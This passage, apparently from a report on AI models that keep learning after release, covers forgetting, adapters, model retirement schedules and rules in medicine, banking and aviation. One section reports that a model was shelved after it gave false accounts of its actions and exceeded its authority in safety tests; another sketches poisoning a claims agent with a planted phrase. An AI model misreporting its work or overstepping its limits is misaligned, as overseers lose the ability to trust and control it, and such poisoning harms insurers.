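A model can forget even without taking on a new task. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times and learns from it only if some attempts succeed and others fail. Once the model solves a problem every time, it stops learning from that problem, and later changes can weaken the skill. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) trained fresh copies of models on the successful answers from such training, either in the original order or shuffled. On programming problems, a Llama model solved 53.2% after training in the original order and 57.0% after training in shuffled order. Replaying past successes reduced forgetting in all six of their settings, but first-try accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.6 points in three of them.

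A claims agent that updated itself after every claim would have to learn from claims in the order they arrived, because it couldn't shuffle in claims it hadn't yet received.

### Adapters and the price of separate weights

If each insurer's agent learns different things, each needs its own weights, which makes the agents more expensive to run. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Developers therefore process many customers' requests together, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them, but they can't do this when each customer has separate weights.

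An adapter avoids most of this cost. It leaves a large weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. In a rank-16 adapter, $B$ is 4,096 × 16 and $A$ is 16 × 4,096, so together they have 131,072 weights, 0.8% as many as the full matrix. The chip applies $W$ to everyone's requests at once and then adds each customer's own correction.

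Suppose 64 customers send requests at the same moment. The chip reads one large matrix if they share all their weights, and 64 if each customer has a separate one. With adapters, the chip reads the shared matrix and 64 corrections, each 1/128 the size of that matrix, which is 1.5 times as much data as when customers share everything.

Whether adapters prevent forgetting is less clear. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* repeats the usual view that they learn less and forget less. But in an experiment with math texts, Marek and colleagues found that an adapter learned less and forgot more than ordinary training. In the Brazilian experiment, the adapter lowered the unrelated test scores by 6.0 points, three times as much as changing all the weights. A small number of new weights can evidently change behavior a lot. Adapters do work well with other remedies. *The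 Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) greatly reduced forgetting by combining them with replay and a penalty on changed outputs.

The clearest advantage of an adapter is that the customer can switch it off and get the original model back. But customers can use adapters only if the model's developer offers them, and OpenAI has decided to end self-serve fine-tuning.

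### New knowledge in an unchanged file

Even if a model forgets nothing when it is updated, its old test reports become out of date. Liu and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to learning after release. Their method, in-cell learning, uses the rounding in compressed models to keep the tested file recoverable.

Developers often compress a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. If neighboring levels are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the file stores every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 as 0.2. In-cell learning leaves the file as it is but lets the running model use a different value from the same interval, such as 0.23. Rounding 0.23 gives 0.2 again, so the operator can always recover the original. The value that the model uses is

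$$w = \hat{w} + M\tanh(z)$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the stored value, $M$ is the distance to the nearer edge of the interval (minus a small safety margin), and training sets $z$ through two thin matrices like those of an adapter. The function $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, so no amount of training can push $w$ out of its interval.

Liu and colleagues prove only this step of their eight-step argument. In practice, one weight out of 1.4 billion ended up outside its interval in each of two long runs.

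Six other steps are based on measurements. With this method, published Qwen3 and Gemma models learned 83–99% of a collection of real facts. A model with eight billion weights then learned six tasks in a row and kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task. The researchers achieved this by replaying earlier material throughout and re-rounding the weights after every second task. Replay had the largest effect they measured. In another sequence, retention of the first task after five more updates was 84.8% with replay and 19.3% without it.

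However, the model became worse at learning. Its score on new tasks, measured right after it learned them, fell from 0.76 to 0.38 over one run of six. It also lost 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, over a full cycle.

Each update uses up some of the room inside the intervals. Without re-rounding, a file can absorb only about 2.3 to 3.4 times as much as the first update added. Re-rounding restores the room but creates a new file, which needs its own tests and scores 0.8 points lower on average. The eighth step, whether an operator can repeat this cycle forever, remains open. Over nine rounds, the scale of the stored values grew by a third and showed no sign of stabilizing. Liu and colleagues haven't yet built a way to run the updated model as efficiently as the compressed original.

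The method would let an insurer restore the tested file exactly, but its claims agent would have to pass another 30,000 tests without a failure after each update.

### Poisoned lessons and private data

A system that learns from its users also learns from dishonest ones. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of launch, after users coaxed it into posting racist messages. Tay was crude and the attack was easy to see, but a patient fraudster would be harder to spot.

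Suppose someone files 50 small, honest claims that all contain the same odd phrase. The agent pays them, no handler objects, and it learns to treat the phrase as a sign of an honest customer. It then pays a large false claim that uses the phrase. The insurer's 30,000 old claims wouldn't expose the problem, because none contains the phrase. Replay might preserve the planted lesson, since it trains the model on its own output. Attackers can also plant material in the data that developers collect for frozen models, but with a self-modifying agent they can see the effect within days and try again. Tested updates at least give the developer time to notice 50 oddly similar claims before training on them.

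Learning from customers' work also requires their permission. TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a German guide for smaller companies, reports that providers say they don't train on business customers' data by default, and advises firms to put that commitment in their contracts. Such terms limit the pooling that both Patel and Drexler rely on. If only 20 of 100 insurers agree to share, a fraud that appears five times a year across all 100 will reach the shared model about once a year.

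Weights can also memorize personal details, and EU law gives people the right to have their data erased. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* reports that the European Data Protection Board wants companies to consider removing or suppressing such data in trained models, even though this is technically difficult. An insurer could discard its own adapter and train another without a customer's data, but removing that data from weights that a hundred insurers share is much harder.

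### Going back

If an update goes wrong, the insurer can quickly reload the previous version, provided it kept a copy, but dealing with what the agent has learned and decided since the update is harder. Suppose the agent updates itself every day, learns something harmful on day 10, and nobody notices until day 40. Going back to the day 9 version would discard a month of useful lessons, and the insurer would still have to recheck about 30,000 claims the agent decided in the meantime. To keep the useful lessons, someone would have to find and remove the bad data, then repeat all the later training.

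To reconstruct an old decision, an insurer needs the exact weights the agent used. A compressed model with 27 billion weights, the largest that Liu and colleagues tested, takes up about 12 gigabytes, so a year of daily copies would take 4.5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Their update files are 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes each, so a year of daily updates would take less than 150 gigabytes. If the agent changed after every one of 1,000 claims a day, the update files would take 37 to 146 terabytes a year. A large insurer could afford this, but it would also have to keep the instructions, notes and software version behind each decision, because any of them could have affected the result.

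### A finished model that failed its tests

A developer can pay for a new version and end up with nothing to sell, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, describes what went wrong. The model sometimes gave a false account of what it had or hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

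OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within its authority and reporting its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). A developer that tested only for ability might well have released the model. A system that approved its own changes based on how many tasks it completed would have had no reason to reject this one.

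Failures like this make every successful release more expensive. If one version in five fails, the developer pays for five and releases four, so each release costs 25% more. By the earlier formula, the best interval between updates would then be about 12% longer.

### Which costs are falling?

Forgetting is becoming easier to control, mainly because replay no longer requires the original data. Developers already use replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, using a mix of some of its published training data and text that the model had written itself. But most of the measurements above come from models with eight billion weights or fewer, and six tasks in a row is far fewer than the hundreds of updates that a learning agent might make in a year.

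Testing is getting cheaper only where computers do it, because cheaper models don't reduce the cost of human checking. Suppose each test claim takes 10,000 tokens, at $5 per million. The insurer can then run 30,000 tests for $1,500. If people also spend five minutes checking each of 1,000 results, at $100 an hour, that adds more than $8,000.

Releasing the most capable models seems to require more safety work and time than it used to. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an earlier Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *path to astra* adds that the company stopped some training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It held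 back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28.

An insurer that trains a small adapter doesn't have to repeat those checks. But it has to wait for them whenever it wants a better underlying model, and it usually has to retrain its adapter when the new model arrives.

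## Which model versions providers offer and businesses choose

An insurer that is happy with its current model can't keep it forever, because providers retire old models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and will shut it down on December 11, 2026. How long a business can keep a model, and what happens to its requests after the model is retired, depend on the provider and on the model name the business uses in those requests.

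### Snapshots and aliases

The claims agent's software names a model in every request it sends to the provider. The name may refer to a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, or to an alias that the provider can move to another version. In January 2026, OpenAI moved the voice model alias gpt-realtime-mini from an October 2025 snapshot to a December one. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers who needed the older version had to request it by its dated name.

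Only some aliases move from one model version to the next. OpenAI is shutting down the alias gpt-5 on the same day as the snapshot it points to, so the alias will never point to GPT-6. Google, by contrast, pointed gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. OpenAI's chat-latest, introduced in May 2026, follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had updated it four times by October 7 and recommends other models for products that businesses depend on.

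When a provider retires a snapshot, requests for it normally fail. The automation company Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would stop working after that date. If this happened to the insurer, claims would pile up, but its staff would know within minutes.

An alias keeps working when the model behind it changes, so a problem is harder to notice. Suppose the new version wrongly rejects one more honest claim in every 1,000. An agent that handles 1,000 claims a day would turn away about 30 more honest customers a month, and the insurer might first learn of the problem from their complaints.

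Google now redirects requests for some retired models to other models. On October 8, 2026, it retired Gemini 3.7 Flash from its developer service and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older model had been out for eight weeks, and Google had advertised that its introductory price would last until the end of the year. Google will retire Gemini 4 Argon, released on October 13, in the same way on December 15, after two weeks' notice, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

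Google tells Argon customers that "existing integrations keep working", because the replacement, Gemini 4 Carbon, accepts the same requests at the same price per token. But it warns that Carbon may do more reasoning on complex tasks, which takes more time and costs more. An insurer that had specified Argon would start getting decisions from a different model.

Google's assurances about older models have not lasted long either. On September 18, it said it was not retiring its Gemini 2.5 models and would keep serving them until further notice. On November 2, it announced the retirement of two of them, and on December 1 it began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

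### What can change under a fixed name

A model's name identifies only part of the system that produces its answers. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how the models processed images and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. The fix improved the models, but if the insurer had spent those three days testing its agent on photos of receipts, it would have had to repeat those tests.

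Buyers are also losing a setting that makes answers more repeatable. A language model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, then picks one at random with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the "temperature". Suppose the only options are "approve" and "reject", and "approve" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1, the model approves the claim 73% of the time. At 0.1, it approves it 99.995% of the time.

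Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, and GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom values for it. Google Cloud advises customers to stop using the setting with its Gemini 3 models and to write explicit rules into the instructions instead. A low temperature never guaranteed identical answers, and it made wrong answers repeatable as well as right ones. But without the setting, the insurer has to repeat each test more often to tell whether the model has changed or its answers just vary from run to run.

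### How long a model lasts

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialized variants, such as those for coding. Previews may get only two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5, announcing its retirement on June 11, 2026. Both the alias and the August 2025 snapshot will have lasted 16 months. But GPT-6.1 Sol, the replacement OpenAI now recommends, did not come out until September 29, so a customer that wanted to move straight to it had only 73 days to test it before GPT-5's retirement.

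GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months, from October 14, 2026, to January 14, 2027, although they don't appear to be specialized variants. OpenAI cited no safety or compliance concern in its notice and did not explain the shorter period. GPT-5.3-Codex is getting six months, although OpenAI gives it as an example of a variant that should get three. A business that relied on the published periods would have planned for the wrong length of time in both cases.

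Anthropic promises customers less notice, at least 60 days according to its *Model deprecations*. In the first half of 2025, it gave about six months' notice for models such as Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but it has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025. Customers can plan further ahead because Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each model, usually a year after release.

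Google's service for larger businesses keeps models longer than its developer service does. Google Cloud sets a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and stops accepting new users of the old model a month before that date. On November 16, 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash among the models that customers could use for discounted work. By then, the developer service had been sending requests for both to other models for more than five weeks. Two customers who ask Google for the same model may therefore get different ones, depending on which service they use.

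| Service | Notice of retirement | How long one model lasted | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months as a rule, three for variants | GPT-5: 16 months | Fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.1: 12 months | Fail |
| Google, developer service | Four weeks or less in recent cases | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 8 weeks | Go to another model |
| Google Cloud | Date set after the next version appears | Gemini 1.5 Pro, second version: 12 months | Usually fail |

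These periods matter because a careful buyer takes time to approve a model. Google Cloud advises customers to get approval from their security, risk and compliance teams early, to repeat every evaluation they ran when they first built the application, and to test how the new model copes with heavy traffic. If a provider offers a model for $L$ days and the insurer takes $a$ days to approve it, then even an insurer that starts on the day of release can use it for only

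$$U = L - a$$

days. If approval takes 90 days, a model that lasts a year gives 275 days of use. In the earlier example, an insurer whose updates cost $9 million did best to update every 300 days, so retirement would force it to update slightly too often. If it waited for a 60-day notice before testing a replacement, it would have no approved model for 30 days. And Gemini 3.7 Flash would have left the developer service before the insurer had finished approving it.

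### Why providers don't keep old models

Anthropic says it retires models to free up computing capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that this forces customers to switch models and ends researchers' access to models they were studying. It has promised to preserve the weights. Google gave a similar reason in September 2026 when it limited its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users.

An old model takes up chips even when few people use it. Suppose keeping one copy ready takes eight chips at $3 an hour each. That costs about $210,000 a year, however many claims the model handles. For one insurer, this is more than twice the cost of a $90,000 update but only about 2% of the cost of a $9 million one. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.

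Retirement schedules don't show what buyers want. A provider could retire a model that thousands of businesses would keep using, because it can earn more by running a newer one on the same chips.

### What providers put in contracts

A notice period on a website is weaker than a contractual right, since the provider can change the website. Google Cloud puts some of its promises in its terms of service. For Gemini products such as the coding tool Code Assist, the terms set how long a feature must stay available after Google announces its discontinuation, but only for the features and services that Google lists.

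An insurer that wanted a frozen model would need a contract that covers more than retirement. Neither an automatic switch to another model nor a fix to the way a model reads images would count as an interruption of service, so the contract would have to require notice of both and give the insurer the right to refuse a switch. It would also have to cover the service through which the insurer buys the model. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models on some of their cloud platforms, so Anthropic's dates may not apply there.

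### A year of long-term support

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform for storing and sharing code, sells stability more directly. In March 2026 it introduced long-term support models for business customers of its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub (2026) said that businesses needed "stability" for "internal security and safety reviews". The first model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, launched on February 5, 2026. GitHub promised to keep it available until February 4, 2027 for business customers, but not for individual subscribers.

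This is good evidence that some businesses want a model to stay unchanged long enough for them to review it. GitHub would have little reason to reserve capacity for a year if no customers had asked. Its stated reason also fits the argument that buyers value stability because their evidence about a model applies to only one version.

But a year is short compared with the five years of standard maintenance that Ubuntu, a widely used operating system, provides for its long-term support versions. GitHub's promise also doesn't keep GPT-5.3-Codex available for longer than OpenAI does, since OpenAI will offer the model directly until April 1, 2027. GitHub's customers mainly gain certainty, because they knew in March 2026 that they could use the model for almost 11 more months. They might have had about six weeks more, because GitHub's *Base and long-term support (LTS) models* counts the year from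 the date GitHub chose the model, not from its launch.

GitHub also replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.3-Codex as the default for organizations that had not approved any other model. It planned to turn the new model on automatically within 60 days, so a business whose security team had not reviewed any models would still have received it unless the business asked GitHub for more time.

### The end of self-serve fine-tuning

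OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning service, which lets customers train their own versions of its models. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting new organizations. On July 2, it excluded organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new training, but they can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

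If the insurer had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its old claims, its version would shut down with GPT-4.1 on January 14, eight days after the insurer lost the ability to train another. It would still have its claims data, but it would need another way to adapt a new model to that data.

OpenAI's announcement gives no reason for the closure, so the closure alone doesn't show that businesses don't want models that learn from their data. Demand may have fallen. In a survey published in January 2026, large companies were moving away from fine-tuning and toward better instructions and a choice of models for different tasks. Google Cloud tells customers that its latest models may be good enough without fine-tuning. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid the cost of serving many separate versions, or the risk of customers training a model out of its safe behavior.

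Google Cloud, by contrast, made fine-tuning generally available for several Gemini 3 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, in October and November 2026. It also offers continuous tuning, in which a customer further trains a model it has already tuned, and is previewing reinforcement learning with customer-defined rewards. OpenAI is leaving the self-serve market while Google expands in it, which suggests that OpenAI's reasons are at least partly specific to the company.

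None of these services is self-modifying, because the customer starts each round of training and decides whether to use the result. As with OpenAI's service, tuning doesn't carry over to new model versions. A Gemini customer, for example, has to tune each new version from the beginning, preferably with new settings.

### What businesses run

Businesses adopt new models quickly but often keep using older ones. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* analyzes records of AI use from more than a thousand of its customers. Of these customers, 17% used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its first month. But in March 2026, 19% still used its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, and 22% used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests Datadog examined.

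Datadog sells tools for monitoring such systems, so it benefits if businesses believe that a growing collection of models is hard to manage. It also warns that its customers use cloud services more than most companies do. Still, these records of what businesses did are better evidence than what executives say they prefer.

The same records suggest why businesses keep using old models. Datadog estimates that 69% of the text customers sent to models was standing instructions, such as company policies and guidance on using tools. Businesses write and adjust these instructions while watching how a particular model responds, and a new model may respond differently. In Xu and colleagues' theory of lock-in, such know-how makes it cheaper to stay with the same model.

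Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), who work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 senior executives at large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. They found that 75% of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its newest models at the time, in live products. Among OpenAI's customers, 46% were using GPT-5.2, and many kept older models because they "work well enough".

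The second figure suggests that businesses adopt new models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, and the survey came out on January 30, so nearly half of OpenAI's customers had put a new model into live use within about seven weeks. This is evidence against the idea that large companies insist on long reviews, though the model may have been doing only minor work. The sample was not random and may overrepresent companies that are ahead in using AI.

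The difference between the two providers may come from the kind of work their models do. In the survey, Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, where executives said they had adopted its models because the models had improved so rapidly. OpenAI led in general chatbots, company knowledge bases and customer support, which businesses had automated earlier. A better model helps a programmer with a hard problem a lot, but adds less to a customer-support system that already answers most questions correctly. If this explanation is right, the same company could want the newest model for its programmers and an old one for processing claims.

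Many companies can do both. More than 70% of Datadog's customers use at least three models, and 81% of the executives surveyed by Wang and colleagues were testing or using at least three families of models. So competition doesn't have to produce a single winner, even within one company.

### When a customer can't accept a change

Averages can hide the needs of individual businesses, as two posts on Google's support forums show. In one, *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a business says its system bases its decisions strictly on that model's output, so even minor changes could put the whole system at risk. It asks how long it can keep the model.

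This customer has the worry that the case for stable systems predicts, yet it had built its system on a preview, the kind of model that providers retire fastest. Google shut down the same preview on its developer service on May 25, 2026, less than three months after launching it and 18 days after releasing the finished version. Buyers may value stability and still fail to check for it, or accept less of it to get a model early.

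The other post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, is by the operator of a family wellness app that has to process its data in Canada. Google had told the operator that the status of the model the app used would change in October 2026. The operator was willing to change models, but the recommended replacements seemed to run only in the United States, in the EU or worldwide. Google added Canadian processing for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 9. In Datadog's records, a customer like this would look the same as one that preferred the old model.

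### Consumers get less choice

OpenAI gives ChatGPT users much less control over model versions than it gives businesses that build on its models. It withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, four months after launch, but businesses can keep calling the model until April 2027. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though business customers could use it in their own custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, existing conversations continued with newer models.

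Some consumers do care which version they get. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored the old model for paying customers within days because so many users complained. Many of them missed GPT-4o's warm manner, and GPT-5's better scores on math and programming tests didn't make up for it. These users wanted stability so they could keep the same companion, which has little to do with reliability.

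They resisted losing a familiar personality, but they might not have objected to every kind of change. A companion that remembers a user's friends and past conversations changes all the time, and people may like it more for that. A product that kept its character while learning about its user could therefore satisfy them. This is close to the middle view, in which knowledge grows while goals stay fixed.

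Personal agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, could eventually provide better evidence of what consumers want from agents that learn. But the number of users alone won't show this, because people may sign up just to get their errands done. It also matters whether an agent only keeps notes, such as that its user prefers morning flights, or can rewrite its own rules about when to ask before spending money.

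### Choosing from a short menu

Almost all of these choices are between tested versions. Businesses decide whether to keep a snapshot, move to a newer one or follow an alias, but providers have rarely offered them a model that changes itself. Even Cursor, which updates its coding models frequently, releases those updates itself. The records therefore show how quickly businesses accept changes that a provider has tested, but provide much less evidence about changes that nobody has approved.

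Two businesses can keep an old model for reasons that would lead them to opposite choices about a self-modifying one. Suppose a new model would save two insurers $50,000 each, but testing it and rewriting the instructions would cost $90,000. The first insurer keeps its old model only because of that cost, so it might welcome an agent that improved by itself and delivered the savings without the project. The second keeps its old model because it fears mistakes it wouldn't notice, so it would reject such an agent even if it were free. Both would appear in Datadog's records and the executive survey as customers who kept an old model.

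Quick adoption is just as ambiguous. A company that starts using GPT-5.2 within seven weeks may be eager for any improvement in performance. Or it may accept the change because OpenAI has tested the model, its own staff have compared it with the old one, and they can switch back if it disappoints. A self-modifying agent would remove some of these safeguards.

Prices would be more informative, but GitHub includes long-term support in its business plans. If it sold the support separately, the share of customers who paid for it would show how much they valued stability. A provider could also sell two versions of the same claims agent, only one of which is allowed to rewrite its own checklists, and see which customers renewed after a year.

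Google Cloud offers a "Memory Bank" for agents, which lets customers read, edit or delete what an agent has stored, look through earlier revisions and set an expiry date. Google evidently thinks that businesses want agents that learn, and that they want to be able to inspect and undo what the agents have learned. This is a seller's guess about demand, though Google can draw on more customers than most sellers can.

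## Rules on changing AI in medicine, banking and aviation

In some industries, regulators decide how much a seller may change an AI system, so purchases there are weaker evidence of what businesses want. A hospital may use frozen software because it prefers stability or because the law doesn't let anyone sell it any other kind. The rules differ widely between sectors, and several are still drafts.

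### Approving changes before they happen

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices, including software that diagnoses patients. If a manufacturer later needs to change a device, it generally has to file a new application, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This slows improvements to an AI model that could benefit from retraining every few months. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe future changes in the first application, and Congress wrote the idea into law in 2022.

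The result is the predetermined change control plan. According to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, a plan lists each change and the performance the changed device must reach. It also sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release the change, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes individually and together. For example, if a manufacturer trained its software on lung scans from two brands of scanner, its plan could list retraining on a third, set the accuracy the new version must reach on all three, and describe the test.

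Before releasing a change, the manufacturer checks that the plan lists it, that its staff followed the plan's methods, and that the new version met the targets. If so, it records the change and releases it without another FDA review. If the new version misses a target, the manufacturer usually has to file a new application.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how this worked for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. Fibresolve is a "locked" device, meaning its model does not change during use. Its manufacturer retrained the model under a plan that the FDA had authorized along with the original version. The new version had to meet the original's targets for identifying sick patients and clearing healthy ones, tested on patients whose data had not been used to train it. The manufacturer also checked that the new version did about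 as well as the old one within subgroups of patients.

Fixed targets limit the slow decline that Feng and colleagues simulated, in which every version is slightly worse than the last. A device that starts well above its targets could still slip down to them, but no further. The FDA has a similar safeguard against decline from one product to the next. Many manufacturers get a device authorized by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, they have to compare theirs with the version that existed before those changes. Otherwise, a device altered by a series of changes that the FDA never reviewed could become the standard for the next company's product.

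*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning" and does not allow new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. If a device retrained itself under a plan, each new version would have to pass the plan's tests before doctors used it, so the plans support the middle view.

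### Why do so few devices have a plan?

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43 of them (5.4%) had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

Manufacturers might see little demand for devices that change, or they might find the plans too expensive. A simple calculation suggests another possibility. Let $P$ be the cost of preparing a plan, including any delay to the first authorization. The manufacturer expects to make $n$ significant changes, the plan covers a share $q$ of them, and each application it avoids saves $s$. The plan is worthwhile if

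$$nqs > P$$

Suppose the plan costs $100,000 and each avoided application saves $50,000. A manufacturer that expects to make only one change would save at most $50,000, so it shouldn't write a plan. One that expects six changes and can foresee half of them would save $150,000, so it should. But if it can foresee only a quarter of them, it would save $75,000, which is less than the plan costs. Manufacturers that want to change their devices often may therefore still skip the plan, because they can't describe enough of the changes in advance.

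The low figure is weak evidence that manufacturers don't want to change their devices, because plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need a new application. Manufacturers of the other 751 devices can still make smaller changes on their own and file an application for larger ones.

The evidence on cost is mixed. Dabek and colleagues found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience, which counts against the idea that only large, practiced companies can manage it, though it could still cost manufacturers more than it saves them. They call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and attribute it to "unidentified barriers".

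There are some signs that having to foresee changes is one of those barriers. Some commenters on the FDA's draft guidance asked the agency to let plans cover more types of change. A plan also applies only to the device version the FDA authorized with it. If the manufacturer makes a significant change that the plan doesn't list, it has to file a new application and establish the plan again. A company that expects to switch to a better kind of model within a year might never use the plan it paid for.

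Timing probably matters too. The FDA authorized the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023 and didn't finish its guidance until December 2024, so many manufacturers must have designed their devices before they knew exactly what a plan should contain. A better test of demand would be to count the devices, among the 751 without plans, that later went back to the FDA with significant changes. A high count would mean that manufacturers wanted change but found the plans unsuitable or too expensive, while a very low one would make low demand the more likely explanation.

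Hospitals may also hesitate to buy a device that can change without their noticing. Of the 43 plans, 74% specified how the manufacturer would notify users of changes. Of those, 70% relied on new labels or instructions for use, and only 30% on writing to customers directly. A hospital that wanted to retest its device after every change could easily miss an update.

### No learning in critical drug manufacturing

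Europe's draft rules for drug factories are much stricter. They would form Annex 22 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards that factories have to meet. The draft, posted as *Annex 22* by PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectors, covers critical uses, where a model directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only frozen models for these uses. Models that learn automatically during use "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

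The draft also excludes models that might give different outputs for identical inputs, and it names large language models among them. A language model that checked batches of medicine would therefore break the rule even if its weights never changed. A frozen image model that always gave the same result for the same photo of a vial could pass.

The factory would also have to control changes around the model. If it bought vials made of slightly different glass, it would have to consider retesting its image model and justify any decision not to. It would have to watch for gradual changes too, such as a lamp over the production line growing dimmer.

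The draft requires the factory to record how many times it has used each set of test data. This is important for any model that changes often, because repeated testing gives bad versions more chances to pass. Suppose an unfit version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the factory tries 20 unfit versions, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

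A learning system that proposed a new version every night would reach that point in less than three weeks, unless the factory kept collecting new test cases.

The ban may not last. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Good manufacturing practice* page, responses to a 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing technologies such as generative AI. The agency organized a workshop for June 30 and July 1, 2026, and asked experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive models and how a factory should validate them. It also asked whether safeguards can stay effective when the underlying model changes, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of safeguards and human oversight to be enough.

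Annex 22 still had no final text as of August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026). The EMA could allow generative AI in the final version without allowing learning in use, because a factory can use a language model with frozen weights.

### Banks have more freedom

US bank regulators leave most decisions about changing models to the banks. In April 2026, three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on banks' statistical models with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), or SR 26-2, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It says that when and how a bank validates a model depends partly on the "frequency and scope of model changes". A bank that retrains a fraud model every month would presumably check it more often than one it leaves unchanged for a year, though a small adjustment might need only a light check.

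This makes change more expensive, but the guidance doesn't assume that an unchanged model stays safe. It recommends monitoring whether a model still works as products, customers and markets change, and adjusting or rebuilding it if necessary. It also allows for cases where a bank may urgently need to use a model before validating it, when the bank could limit how it uses the model or monitor it more closely.

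The guidance isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. A bank that used an agent like the insurer's would have to decide for itself whether the agent could rewrite its own fraud checklist. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, the agencies plan to request information about how banks use such systems. The responses could be unusually good evidence of what cautious buyers choose when no specific rule applies.

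### Aircraft that learn only on the ground

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed rules on AI. EASA's position, as quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, is that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers would train their models offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented process.

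Suppose a camera system that helps pilots find the runway performs badly in snow. The airline could detect the problem by monitoring the system, and the aircraft could record images for the developer. But the developer would have to train a new version on the ground and put it through the change process before it flew. This is much like the separation between learning and use that Drexler recommends.

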